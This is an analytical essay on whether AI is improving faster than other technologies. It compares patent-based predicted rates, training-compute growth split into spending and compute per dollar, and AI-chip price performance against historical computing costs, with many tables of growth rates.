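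The rate for integrated circuits is 36.5 percent in the preprint but 42 percent in the patent application. The two may differ because the first is a measurement and the second a prediction. Triulzi and Magee list a measured rate of 36.3 percent for processors and a patent-based prediction of 43.6 percent. Using 42 percent as the threshold would leave fewer than 201 domains above Moore's law.

The predicted rates differ more when the researchers change how they calculate centrality. Triulzi and colleagues had scored the patents that a domain cites, while Singh and colleagues score the domain's own patents. Across the 1,757 domains, the two scores have a correlation of 0.97, and the average prediction changes by only one percentage point. But the maximum drops from 262 to 230 percent, and one domain's rate changes by 122 points. Counting each patent in every overlap it belongs to, instead of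 only the largest, changes some rates by more than 60 points, so the order of the fastest domains depends partly on how the researchers score and count patents.

### Predictions above the measured range

Every prediction above k = 0.651, the highest rate measured among the 30 domains, is an extrapolation, including the predictions for the 20 fastest domains.

Electronic computation has the highest centrality score of the 30 domains, at 0.763. Optical telecommunication is next at 0.643, which corresponds to a predicted k of about 0.46. Predictions between about 0.46 and 1 therefore rely on a part of the line with only one measured technology, and those above about 1 are beyond the last data point. A domain needs a score of about 0.90 to reach the top prediction of 2.288.

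The only technology in that stretch, electronic computation, does not support the line. Triulzi and Magee publish a prediction for each measured domain, based on the centrality of the patents it cites. They predict a k of 1.02 for electronic computation, but the measured k is 0.33.

| Domain | Measured k | Predicted k |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic computation | 0.330 | 1.020 |
| 3D printing | 0.376 | 0.516 |
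| Semiconductor memory | 0.432 | 0.454 |
| Processors | 0.363 | 0.436 |
| Wireless telecommunication | 0.504 | 0.425 |
| Optical telecommunication | 0.651 | 0.375 |
| MRI | 0.475 | 0.343 |
| Genome sequencing | 0.293 | 0.124 |

If the fastest software domain fell short of its prediction by the same proportion as electronic computation, its k would be about 0.74 instead of 2.288, which is between the highest rates in the two measured collections (0.65 and 0.84). One case is not enough to establish this correction, and the measured series for computation leaves out price, so improvement per dollar may have been faster. Still, the only direct check at this level of centrality suggests that the predictions are too high.

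These rates also look doubtful when compounded over ten years. Client-server network management would improve almost nine-billion-fold at k = 2.288, and prepayment for services about 2.5-million-fold at k = 1.472. It is hard to name a performance measure on which either has improved that much. Patents in these fields may be central because other inventors use networks and databases widely, which does not show that the technology itself improves several-fold a year.

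Singh and colleagues defend the method partly by showing that the domains' average centrality scores do not follow a normal distribution around 0.5, as they would if the domains were random samples of patents. This is good evidence that domains differ in centrality, but it does not test whether the formula holds for the most central ones. Cross-validation cannot test that either, because it uses only the 30 measured domains. Benson and Magee report that correlations in their earlier patent-based model held for 12 years into the future, from 2001 to 2013, but they had not measured software.

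### How wide the uncertainty is

Basnet and Magee (2021), in *Technological Improvement Rates and Evolution of Energy-Based Therapeutics*, put the uncertainty of a predicted rate at about plus or minus 50 percent. They define that range as one standard deviation, so roughly a third of the true rates should lie outside it. The rates of 12 of the 30 measured domains lie outside it, even though the regression was fitted to these same domains.

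The residuals in the patent application give a similar figure. Their squares sum to 10.68, which for 30 domains and two fitted coefficients gives a standard deviation of about 0.62 in ln k, or a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. Errors on the high side can therefore exceed 50 percent. Neither figure fully covers extrapolation, where the effect of any error in the line's slope grows with distance from the data.

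Taken at face value, the 50 percent gives the top domain a k range of 1.14 to 3.43. To be an outlier among the predictions, an AI series would need a k above 3.43, or growth of about 31 times a year, before allowing for uncertainty in its own k. Few technologies could improve that fast, so a k below 3.43 is weak evidence that an AI rate is ordinary.

A high prediction can also seem more credible than it should because other predictions are high. Basnet and Magee used the same approach on medical devices and predicted an improvement rate of 88 percent for microwave and radio-frequency therapies, which are mainly used to destroy diseased tissue. They acknowledge that this is very high but note that Singh and colleagues found many domains above 90 percent. Those rates come from essentially the same regression, so they cannot confirm the 88 percent figure. Supply Side Liberal proposes testing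 the predictions by choosing domains at random and studying their actual progress in detail. To be useful for ranking AI, the sample would need to include many software domains.

### What the predictions can contribute to a ranking of AI

Despite these problems, the list is worth using because it covers nearly the whole patent system, including technologies that are obscure or hard to measure. It also offers the only broad comparison with software. One reason to expect software to improve quickly does not depend on citations. Programmers deliberately divide programs into modules that they can change separately, which should speed up improvement according to the theory of component interactions that Basnet and Magee tested on measured technologies.

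The list is most useful for rates below about 0.46, where measured technologies support the line. For instance, a k of 0.40 ranks near the top tenth, and that position is reasonably well founded. At higher rates, the list can still show how many predictions exceed an AI rate, but not how many technologies improve faster than AI. At least 23 domains have predictions above a k of 1.19 (a seven-month doubling), but no performance record confirms any of these predictions. The 23 are the 20 fastest domains, plus the design of liquid-crystal displays, electronic commerce and data security in distributed computing.

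The list contains little about machine learning itself. US patents on artificial intelligence have their own class, 706, but no domain based on it appears in the tables of the largest, fastest or slowest domains. This narrows the predicted rate of any such domain very little, to between 3.4 and 142.1 percent.

Two domains in the tables are more closely related to AI. One combines G06N, the international class that includes neural networks and machine learning, with a US class for document presentation and user interfaces. Its predicted rate is 182.3 percent, or about a 6.2-fold improvement each year, but it has only 123 patents, and Singh and colleagues describe it as methods of presenting information on the web. The other covers image analysis and digital watermarking. It has 41,081 patents and a predicted rate of 42.1 percent, which means doubling every 20 months, slightly faster than Moore's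 law.

Image analysis is the better guide, since it has far more patents and its prediction lies within the range that measured technologies support. But it includes older techniques as well as machine learning. Its patents also end in June 2015, two years before researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

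## Training compute and the part played by spending

An AI series can be ranked against other technologies only if it measures a rate of improvement. This most needs checking for training compute, which grows by a factor of about 5 each year (k = 1.61), because a developer can double it by running the same chips for twice as long, without any technology improving.

### Intensive and extensive measures

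Physicists distinguish intensive quantities, such as density, from extensive ones, such as mass. Two identical iron bars together have twice the mass of one but the same density. In technology, watts per dollar, energy per kilogram and calculations per watt are intensive. Total chips sold, total power used and total investment are extensive.

To test a series, imagine that someone buys twice as much of the same product at the same price. If the series doubles, it is extensive. It is then the product of two things:

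total performance = spending × performance per dollar

When quantities multiply, their values of k add up, so

k of the total = k of spending + k of performance per dollar

Only the last term is an improvement rate. Attracting money does not count against a technology in this test, because research spending that leads to a better chip raises performance per dollar. Buying more of the same chips does not raise performance per dollar.

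The two terms can differ widely, as they have in the market for AI chips. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT (a k of about 1.8). Yet performance per dollar rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024. Epoch AI calculated this by dividing the computing power of all chips sold by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar then began to double yearly as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but growth in total computing power sold slowed, averaging 2.5 times a year since 2024.

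### Splitting the growth of training compute

If computing per dollar rises by a factor of roughly 1.5 a year, it contributes about 0.41 to the k of 1.61. The remaining 1.20, a factor of about 3.3 a year, has to come from larger budgets, longer runs, better utilization or lower-precision arithmetic. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Lower precision means storing numbers in fewer bits, so that a chip can process more of them per second.

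*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives similar figures. It puts annual growth at 1.5 times for computing per dollar, 2.5 times for investment and about 4 times for the compute of the largest training runs. The first two multiply to 3.75, so together they account for nearly all of the growth in training compute.

More recent estimates give almost the same result. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.36 to 1.66 (k = 0.31 to 0.51). Its dashboard shows training costs growing by a factor of 3.5 a year (k = 1.25). The central values of k add up to 1.65, slightly more than the 1.61 for training compute, though the chip estimate starts in 2023 and the compute estimate in 2020.

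Subtracting the growth of costs from the growth of compute is the more complete method. The result, 1.61 − 1.25 = 0.36, includes any gains from utilization and lower precision because it compares total FLOP with total dollars. Longer runs count as spending because using a cluster for longer costs more.

The share of growth explained by spending, however, depends on the estimates used. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90 percent interval 2.0 to 2.9), or k = 0.88. A suitable comparison is Epoch AI's finding that frontier training compute has grown by a factor of 4.17 a year since 2018, or k = 1.43. On these figures, spending explains 61 percent of the growth in compute, compared with 78 percent on the dashboard's figures,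 and leaves a k of 0.55 for better technology.

Individual models allow a rough check. Epoch AI lists compute and cost, in 2023 dollars, for models that include these three:

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

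From GPT-3 to Grok 4, a span of 5.1 years, training compute rose about 1,600-fold and its cost rose 250-fold. The k of compute is therefore 1.44, of which spending accounts for 1.08 and FLOP per dollar for 0.36. Other pairs of models would give very different results. The same list puts ViT-G/14, a Google image model from 2021, at 5.8 × 10²² FLOP for $4,000, which is over ten times as much computation per dollar as for Grok 4 four years later. Some of the cost estimates must be far off, or not comparable, so any estimate of the split should rely on trends across many models.

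### Chips, time and speed

Training compute can also be split without using prices, as the product of the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the length of the run, and utilization. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of the first three factors for frontier models since 2018.

| Component | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 0.52 |
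| Length of run | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 0.43 |
| Speed per chip | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 0.34 |

The growth rates of the three components add up to 1.29, rather than the 1.43 measured directly, because Epoch AI lacks data on some components for some models. Utilization grew by a factor of about 1.1 a year (k = 0.10), but data were available for only 22 models. More chips and longer runs account for 73 percent of the growth that the three components explain.

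Even speed per chip overstates the rate of improvement, because newer chips cost more. Nvidia's GB300 is about 200 times as fast as its P100 from 2016, but it costs 5.5 times as much. On a logarithmic scale, the higher price offsets about a third of the gain in speed.

Longer training runs are the clearest example of growth without improvement. Runs have become 26 to 50 percent longer each year, but many now exceed 100 days, and Epoch AI expects the increase to slow to 10 to 20 percent a year through 2030. Developers want to finish sooner so that they can use new methods in their next model. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* assumes a maximum run length of one year and puts growth in the computing power that developers use for frontier training at about 2.4 times a year. If runs stopped getting longer while chips and everything else kept improving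 as before, training compute would grow only about 2.4 times a year, and its k would drop to 0.88.

The choice of models has an equally large effect:

- All notable AI models since 2010 show growth of 4.4 times a year, which Epoch AI attributes mostly to increased spending.
- Frontier models since 2018 show about 4 times a year, and the largest language models since mid-2020 about 5 times, according to Epoch AI.
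- Notable language models between June 2017 and May 2024 show as much as 9 times a year.

The last figure, a k of 2.20, is nearly as high as the top patent-based prediction of 2.288. It is so high because language models started out much smaller than the largest AI systems of the time and caught up with them around 2020, after developers had begun to use as much computation for language as others already used in other areas of AI.

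### Supercomputers and data centers

Supercomputers offer a second way to separate quantity from quality, because their power use and hardware cost are easier to estimate than a developer's training budget. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) finds that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months (a factor of 2.5 a year), while their power needs doubled every year. According to Epoch AI, their hardware cost doubled every 13 months. Summit, the AI supercomputer that used the most power in January 2019, had a capacity of 13 megawatts. Epoch AI puts the capacity of xAI's Colossus at 280 megawatts.

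The same subtraction works for individual data centers and for a whole company. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI energy use* puts the doubling time for power capacity at ten months. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 100,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents (the H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip) between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. Its data center power rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts in the same two years.

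| Series | k of computing power | Quantity subtracted | k of quantity | k left for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers | 0.92 | Power | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 0.92 | Hardware cost | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| Largest data center | 1.19 | Power | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| OpenAI's total computing | 1.42 | Power | 1.13 | 0.29 |

Although the totals range from 0.92 to 1.42, the part attributable to improvement is between 0.22 and 0.36 in every row. The series differ mostly in how fast someone is buying hardware and power. The last row is weaker evidence than the others because Epoch AI derived OpenAI's computing power from its electrical power and from assumptions about its mix of chips, so the efficiency gain in that row comes from chip specifications. But independent estimates of energy efficiency fall in the same range. The leading AI chips have improved by about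 40 percent a year (k = 0.34) and a broader set of chips by 26 percent (k = 0.23).

Counting chips instead of watts or dollars makes the improvement look larger. Bond's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an investment firm's slide deck that cites Epoch AI, divides the same growth of 2.5 times a year into 1.6 times as many chips per cluster and 1.6 times the performance per chip. Better chips then account for half of the growth, compared with 24 percent using watts and 30 percent using dollars. Dollars and watts are better denominators for an improvement rate because a newer chip can be larger, draw more power and cost more than an older one.

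### Less public data since 2025

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year, but probably used less training compute. OpenAI has not published a figure for either model. If the estimate is right, training compute is a poor stand-in for performance, since a better model can use less of it than its predecessor. A trend fitted only to record-breaking models, as in the MIT group's method, would not show this reversal.

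No reliable public estimates exist for the closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's data on closed frontier models are limited after early 2025, and the list of training costs ends with Grok 4. The dashboard, updated in November 2026, still gives growth of 5 times a year since 2020, but that figure best describes the period from roughly 2020 to 2025.

Spending is easier to follow than training compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that spending on computing is growing by a factor of 4 a year at Anthropic and 3 a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. These sums cover both training and running models for customers, so they cannot replace the missing compute estimates. Anthropic's growth rate corresponds to a k of 1.39, which is higher than any rate in the MIT domains or the cost series, but it measures only one company's spending.

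Growth driven by spending also has a limit that improvement rates do not share. Total investment in AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year. Leading developers have expanded faster than the industry as a whole by taking a larger share of the world's AI computing power, but eventually that share will stop growing. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require investment to more than double every year, even after accounting for cheaper computing.

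### The 2026 comparison with Moore's law

O'Neill and colleagues' claim that AI far exceeds the traditional pace of technology rests on a chart that mixes the two types of measure. The chart shows doubling times for technical performance, research and development, and investment on one scale, next to Moore's law. They fitted an exponential curve to each series and added 95 percent confidence intervals. The intervals show the uncertainty in each doubling time, but an investment series is still not comparable with transistors per chip.

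Three of the AI trends in their text, converted to k, show the problem:

| Series | Doubling or halving time | k | What doubling the purchase does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 2010–2024 | 5–6 months | 1.39–1.66 | Doubles it |
| Smallest model that can solve a given problem | 3 months (halving) | 2.77 | Leaves it unchanged |
| Difficulty of tasks that models complete | 7 months | 1.19 | Leaves it unchanged for the same model |
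| Moore's law | 2 years | 0.35 | Leaves it unchanged |

The size of the smallest model that can solve a given problem is a real measure of improvement, closely related to algorithmic efficiency. Its k is above even the highest patent-based prediction. Task difficulty also describes the product rather than the amount bought, but it leaves out price, so a developer can raise it by spending more on the next model. These two series support part of the claim, but training compute and investment do not, however short their doubling times. Investment in AI should be compared with investment in earlier technologies during their own booms, such as railroads or telephone networks.

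O'Neill and colleagues are mainly concerned with how exponential growth affects society and the environment. Totals matter for that purpose because, for example, a data center's demand on a power grid depends on how much electricity it uses, whatever its efficiency. Their chart shows that AI is expanding extremely fast, but totals cannot establish that it is improving faster than other technologies.

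A much larger training run can produce a GPT-4, which two copies of GPT-3 cannot match, and this explains why developers spend so much on training compute. A ranking should count the resulting improvement under the model's capability. Ranking the compute as well would count the purchase as a second improvement.

### Historical measures that depend on size

Some measures in the historical datasets also rise with size. An airliner with twice as many seats doubles the MIT measure for passenger aircraft, passengers × miles per hour, without flying any faster. A larger chip holds more transistors even if each transistor stays the same size. By this standard, size can raise the measure in nine of the 30 domains: wireless telecommunication, semiconductor memory, processors, LED lighting, electronic computation, photolithography, electric power transmission, passenger aircraft and milling machines.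 If the rates in these domains count as improvement, excluding training compute may seem unfair.

These measures differ in that each describes a single product. Buying a second airliner does not change the figure for either one, and a manufacturer that wants a larger airliner has to design it. Larger chips are harder to make because each is more likely to contain a defect. By contrast, a developer can extend a training run by a month without designing anything new.

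Supercomputers are a borderline case. Getting 100,000 chips to work as one machine is an engineering achievement, much like building a larger airliner, so the performance of the leading AI supercomputer is reasonably comparable to electronic computation in the MIT set. Both measure speed and leave out price. AI supercomputers improved at 0.92, nearly three times the 0.33 for electronic computation and faster than any of the 30 domains. But when that growth is split by power and cost, at least 70 percent of it comes from size. The MIT data can't be split this way for older computers, so they don't show how much of the 0.33 also came from building larger machines.

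The test therefore works better as a question of degree than as pass or fail. Where data on cost, weight or power exist, growth in size should be subtracted from the rate before the rate is ranked. Where they do not, one can check whether the doubtful series affect the result. Removing all nine from the MIT set lowers the median k only from about 0.15 to 0.14. The highest rate, for optical telecommunication, stays at 0.651 because that series is measured per dollar. A new rate still has to exceed 0.475 to enter the highest tenth. Any growth in size that remains in the nine series makes older technologies appear to have improved faster than they did, which makes it harder for AI to rank high.

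## Computing per dollar in AI chips and earlier computers

Apart from higher spending, training compute has grown mostly because a dollar buys more computing. Computing per dollar has a longer comparable record than any other AI measure, because people paid for calculation long before electronic computers existed. A ranking can therefore compare AI chips with earlier computers as well as with motors and chemicals.

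### The cost of computing since 1850

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, collected prices and speeds for 253 devices, from mechanical calculators to the computers of 2006. On his scale, a computing power of one is that of a clerk who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. He rated the earliest machines by how fast they add and the latest by how fast they run benchmark programs. He calculated a machine's cost as the cost of owning it for a year, assuming 10 percent interest after inflation, 10 percent depreciation and 2,000 hours of use, plus estimated operating costs.

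By this measure, the price of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006. That is an average k of 0.19, but nearly all of the fall came after 1945.

Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to 2022 for central processing units (CPUs), which run most programs on an ordinary computer, and graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and have become the standard chips for AI. Their percentages come from base-10 logarithms, so they must be multiplied by 2.303 to match Nordhaus's, which are 100 × k. Their decline of 1.4 percent a year for CPUs after 2015 is therefore a k of 0.032, and their 8.1 percent for GPUs is 0.19.

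| Period | What the series covers | k | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | Calculators and early computers (Nordhaus) | 0.01 | No clear trend |
| 1945–1955 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 0.43 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 0.36 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 0.22 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 0.74 | 11 months |
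| 1995–2006 | Computers (Nordhaus) | 0.61 | 14 months |
| 2000–2005 | CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 0.21 | 3.3 years |
| 2015–2022 | CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 0.03 | 21 years |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 0.33 | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | 0.19 | 3.7 years |

The rate of improvement in computing per dollar rose and then fell. Farmer and Lafond cite Nordhaus's study, among others, as evidence of a rising rate of improvement, but his data end in 2006, shortly after the fastest two decades. His figures are not exactly comparable with Coyle and Hampton's, because he priced whole computers and they priced only chips. However, improvement slowed for both CPUs and GPUs within Coyle and Hampton's own data.

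Part of the explanation is the end of Dennard scaling, which until about 2004 let engineers double the number of transistors on a chip without increasing its power use. After that, heat stopped manufacturers from raising clock speeds, so they added more processor cores instead. Extra cores help with a task that a computer can split into parts, but much less with one whose steps must run in order.

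Coyle and Hampton's benchmarks reflect this. They used four scores from a standard industry test, two for the time to finish one task and two for throughput, the number of tasks finished in a given time. For 2015–2022, k ranges from 0.12 on one throughput score to −0.14 on one single-task score. The negative value means that the cost of that kind of computing rose. The 0.03 in the table is the average of all four.

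### Moore's law and the other historical rates

People use the name Moore's law for several different rates. Gordon Moore observed in 1965 that transistor density had doubled every year, which is a k of 0.69. Nordhaus uses a later version with a doubling every 18 months, or 0.46. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use the common version of two years, or 0.35, and consider it roughly right for FLOP per second per dollar too. Whether AI beats Moore's law therefore depends on the version used. A k of 0.40 is above the two-year rate but below the other two.

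In the two collections of measured rates, no entry for computers or their parts gives the cost of a calculation. Triulzi and Magee's rates for processors (0.363), memory (0.432) and electronic computation (0.330) leave out price, and Farmer and Lafond's rates for transistors (0.50) and DRAM (0.45) cover only the cost of a component.

Measures that leave out price can miss most of the improvement in computing. In Nordhaus's data, the median machine of the 1980s was about twice as fast as that of the 1970s (k = 0.08), but the median cost of computing power fell to less than a tenth (k = 0.29). This is probably because the data began to include cheap personal computers, many of which were slower than the large machines. From the 1980s to the 1990s, k was 0.54 for the increase in speed and 0.74 for the fall in cost. The MIT rate for electronic computation therefore probably understates how fast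 computing improved for a buyer.

The energy efficiency of computing has improved at a similar long-run rate. Koomey's *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* puts the doubling time of computations per kilowatt-hour at 1.5 years since 1975 (k = 0.46), with a comparable pace since 1946. Progress slowed from about 2000, and by 2015 a doubling took 2.5 years (k = 0.28), according to AI Impacts' *Electrical efficiency of computing*. Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* reports a k of 0.34 for leading AI chips, which is somewhat faster than the rate for computers in general by 2015 but slower than their rate over the twentieth century.

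### How much computing a dollar buys in AI chips

Epoch AI fitted a trend to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. It also fitted separate trends to three smaller groups. Its newest estimate, based on 24 AI chips, is that performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, the figure used above to split the growth of training compute.

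| Chips | Number | Period | Doubling time | k | Interval for k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPUs, 32-bit | 470 | 2006–2021 | 2.46 years | 0.28 | 0.25–0.31 |
| GPUs with 16-bit figures | 91 | Within 2006–2021 | 2.30 years | 0.30 | 0.19–0.41 |
| GPUs used in AI research | 26 | Within 2006–2021 | 2.07 years | 0.33 | 0.22–0.45 |
| Best value each month | 57 | Within 2006–2021 | 2.95 years | 0.23 | 0.20–0.27 |
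| AI chips, weighted by spending | 24 | 2023–2025 | 1.7 years | 0.40 | 0.31–0.51 |

The last row gives a 90 percent interval, and the others give 95 percent intervals. The newest estimate is the highest, but it is based on only 12 quarterly points, and most of the gain came with the switch to Blackwell chips. Epoch AI puts performance at about 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.4 × 10¹² in the last quarter of 2025. Calculating k from those two points alone gives 0.33, compared with the fitted 0.40.

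A longer comparison suggests that 0.40 is not just a product of those three years. Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 did at launch in 2016, which is also a k of 0.40 over nine years. But Rahman (2024) estimated a k of only 0.26 in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. That estimate is for leading data center chips, and Epoch AI priced each chip at an eighth of the cost of an eight-GPU server, including the equipment that connects the GPUs. The newest estimate covers only the chip or module, so it leaves out any cost that has moved to the rest of the server.

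Because the average is weighted by spending, it would also rise if buyers switched from Nvidia's GB300 to Google's TPU v6e, a chip designed for AI, even if neither chip had changed. The TPU v6e offers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300 in Epoch AI's table. Much of that gap arises because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit margin.

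A similar problem affects the 26 GPUs used in research. Their faster rate may only mean that laboratories spent more on top chips over time. Epoch AI regards the doubling time of 2.46 years for all GPUs as more reliable for that period.

### Number formats

A 32-bit number is precise to about seven decimal digits, and many AI calculations need far fewer, so manufacturers have added faster 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit formats. On an ideal chip, halving the bits per number doubles the operations per second.

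Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) keeps to 32 bits throughout so that chips of different ages are comparable. Epoch AI's newest estimate uses a different correction and multiplies the peak number of operations per second by the number of bits in each. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score. For operations per dollar, without the correction,

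k of operations per dollar = k of bit-operations per dollar + yearly fall in ln(bits per number)

Moving from 32 bits to 4 bits over ten years multiplies the number of operations by eight and adds 0.21 to k. The gain can't continue indefinitely, since 4 bits can be halved only twice more before reaching a single bit.

Published estimates differ on how much the number format affects the rate of improvement. Epoch AI lists a 2019 analysis by Bergal in which GPU performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years at 32 bits (k = 0.16), every 3.0 years at 16 bits (k = 0.23), and every 1.8 years for a 16-bit operation that multiplies and adds in one step (k = 0.39). Epoch AI's larger sample shows no significant difference between 32 and 16 bits, and it suspects that Bergal's fastest rate comes from having only nine data points. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware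 has doubled every 2.3 years*, also finds similar trends in speed at both widths, but with additional gains from formats and circuits designed for AI.

The corrected rate is better for a ranking because Nordhaus's method also converts operations to a standard 32-bit unit, as Coyle and Hampton explain, so the historical record also excludes gains from shorter numbers. Shorter numbers do save developers money when a model works equally well with them. But that saving depends on how developers train and run the model, so it overlaps with algorithmic efficiency, and counting it under both measures would inflate the combined rate.

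### Purchase price, rental price and achieved speed

Most estimates use purchase prices. Our World in Data, for example, leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. An hourly rental price has to cover all of these, along with the chip's loss of value and the owner's profit.

Under Nordhaus's assumptions of 10 percent interest and 10 percent depreciation, a $30,000 H100 costs its owner $6,000 a year. That is $3 an hour if the chip is used for 2,000 hours a year, but 75 cents if it is used for 8,000. Rents can therefore fall because owners use their chips for more hours, even if the chips' purchase price and performance stay the same.

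Competition also affects the price of computing. Coyle and Hampton tracked what Amazon charged British customers to rent computers, adjusted for inflation and performance. Prices fell most steeply in late 2013, when rivals entered the market, and have fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s. This pattern reflects the market more than the hardware. Rental prices include the cloud provider's profit margin on top of the hardware seller's margin, which is already in the purchase price.

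Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Hardware* takes its performance figures from manufacturers' datasheets, which give a chip's peak speed. Real speed also depends on software, memory and the connections between chips. The choice of benchmark can also change the measured rate of improvement. Nordhaus compared two benchmarks on the same 30 personal computers over 11 months, and performance per dollar rose at a k of 0.24 on one and 0.38 on the other, a difference he could not explain.

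On Epoch AI's scale, where an H100 at its 2025 price scores 1, the H100 scored 0.80 in the first quarter of 2023 and the GB300, for example, scored 2.30 in the second quarter of 2025. That is a gain of 2.9 times in 2.25 years, or k = 0.47. In the table below, the first row and the H100's later price come from Epoch AI's data. The other rows add assumptions about format, rent and utilization, chosen only to illustrate the size of each effect.

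| Choice | Gain per dollar | k |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of bits, purchase price, peak speed | 2.9 times | 0.47 |
| H100 at its lower 2025 price | 2.3 times | 0.37 |
| 16 bits on the H100, 8 bits on the GB300 | 5.8 times | 0.78 |
| 16 bits on the H100, 4 bits on the GB300 | 11.5 times | 1.09 |
| Yearly rent rises from 40 to 50 percent of the purchase price | 2.3 times | 0.37 |
| Utilization falls from 40 to 30 percent | 2.2 times | 0.34 |
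| 4 bits, higher rent and lower utilization together | 6.9 times | 0.86 |
| Same number of bits, higher rent and lower utilization | 1.7 times | 0.24 |

Estimates of k for the same two chips range from 0.24 to 1.09. Number format has the largest effect, and changing it can raise a middling rate above that of every technology in either collection. The format rows are also based on the assumption that each chip's speed exactly doubles when the number of bits halves. If the GB300's design speeds up 4-bit arithmetic by more than that, its gain at 16 bits is smaller than 2.9 times.

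A longer window reduces these effects. Between the P100 and the GB300, the same move from 16 to 4 bits raises k from 0.40 to 0.55, because the fourfold gain is spread over nine years. Anyone who quotes a very high rate for AI chips should therefore give the number formats and the years.

### Memory shortages and prices in 2026

Hardware can also become more expensive. Epoch AI's series ends in the fourth quarter of 2025 because sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete, so the k of 0.40 does not include 2026 prices. Even a longer series would miss a price rise caused by a memory shortage, because every chip except the H100 is listed at a single price for as long as it is on sale.

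If more expensive memory raises the price of an AI chip by 20 percent and its speed stays the same, the logarithm of performance per dollar falls by 0.18. At a k of 0.40, that cancels about five and a half months of progress. A 49 percent rise would cancel a full year. If higher prices canceled all of the progress in 2026, the average k since the start of 2023 would drop from about 0.40 to 0.30.

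A rise in memory prices would not be historically unusual. The logarithm of cost in Farmer and Lafond's DRAM series fell by an average of 0.45 a year, but the yearly changes had a standard deviation of 0.38. If these changes are normally distributed, as their model assumes, the cost of memory rises in about one year in eight. Coyle and Hampton also mention the pandemic and the subsequent chip shortage as possible reasons for the slow progress of CPUs, although the slowdown began earlier. One expensive year is weak evidence of the long-term rate, but it can noticeably change an estimate that covers only three years.

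### Where AI chips rank

With number format held constant, AI chips rank high in both collections of measured rates but are not outliers in either.

| Rate | k | Rank among the MIT domains | Rank among the cost series |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2023–2025 | 0.40 | 5th of 31 | 5th of 67 |
| Low end of the interval | 0.31 | 11th | 6th |
| High end of the interval | 0.51 | 2nd | 3rd |
| All GPUs, 2006–2021 | 0.28 | 12th | 6th |
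| P100 to GB300, from 16 to 4 bits | 0.55 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Computers, 1945–1980 (Nordhaus) | 0.37 | 6th | 5th |
| Computers, 1985–1995 (Nordhaus) | 0.74 | 1st | 2nd |

At 0.40, AI chips are below the 0.475 needed for the highest tenth of the MIT domains, although the interval extends above that. They are in the highest tenth of the cost series only because those series include chemicals. Among the 23 cost series that are not for chemicals, they would again rank fifth, well below the 0.58 needed for the highest tenth. If added to the eight MIT domains that handle data, they would rank fourth, behind optical telecommunication, wireless telecommunication and semiconductor memory.

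The MIT group kept only record-breaking products. The closest equivalent for GPUs is to track the best value on sale each month, which gives a rate of 0.23. That would rank only 14th, just below photolithography. The data end in 2021 and so exclude the newest chips, but the fifth-place ranking is itself based on a short and recent period.

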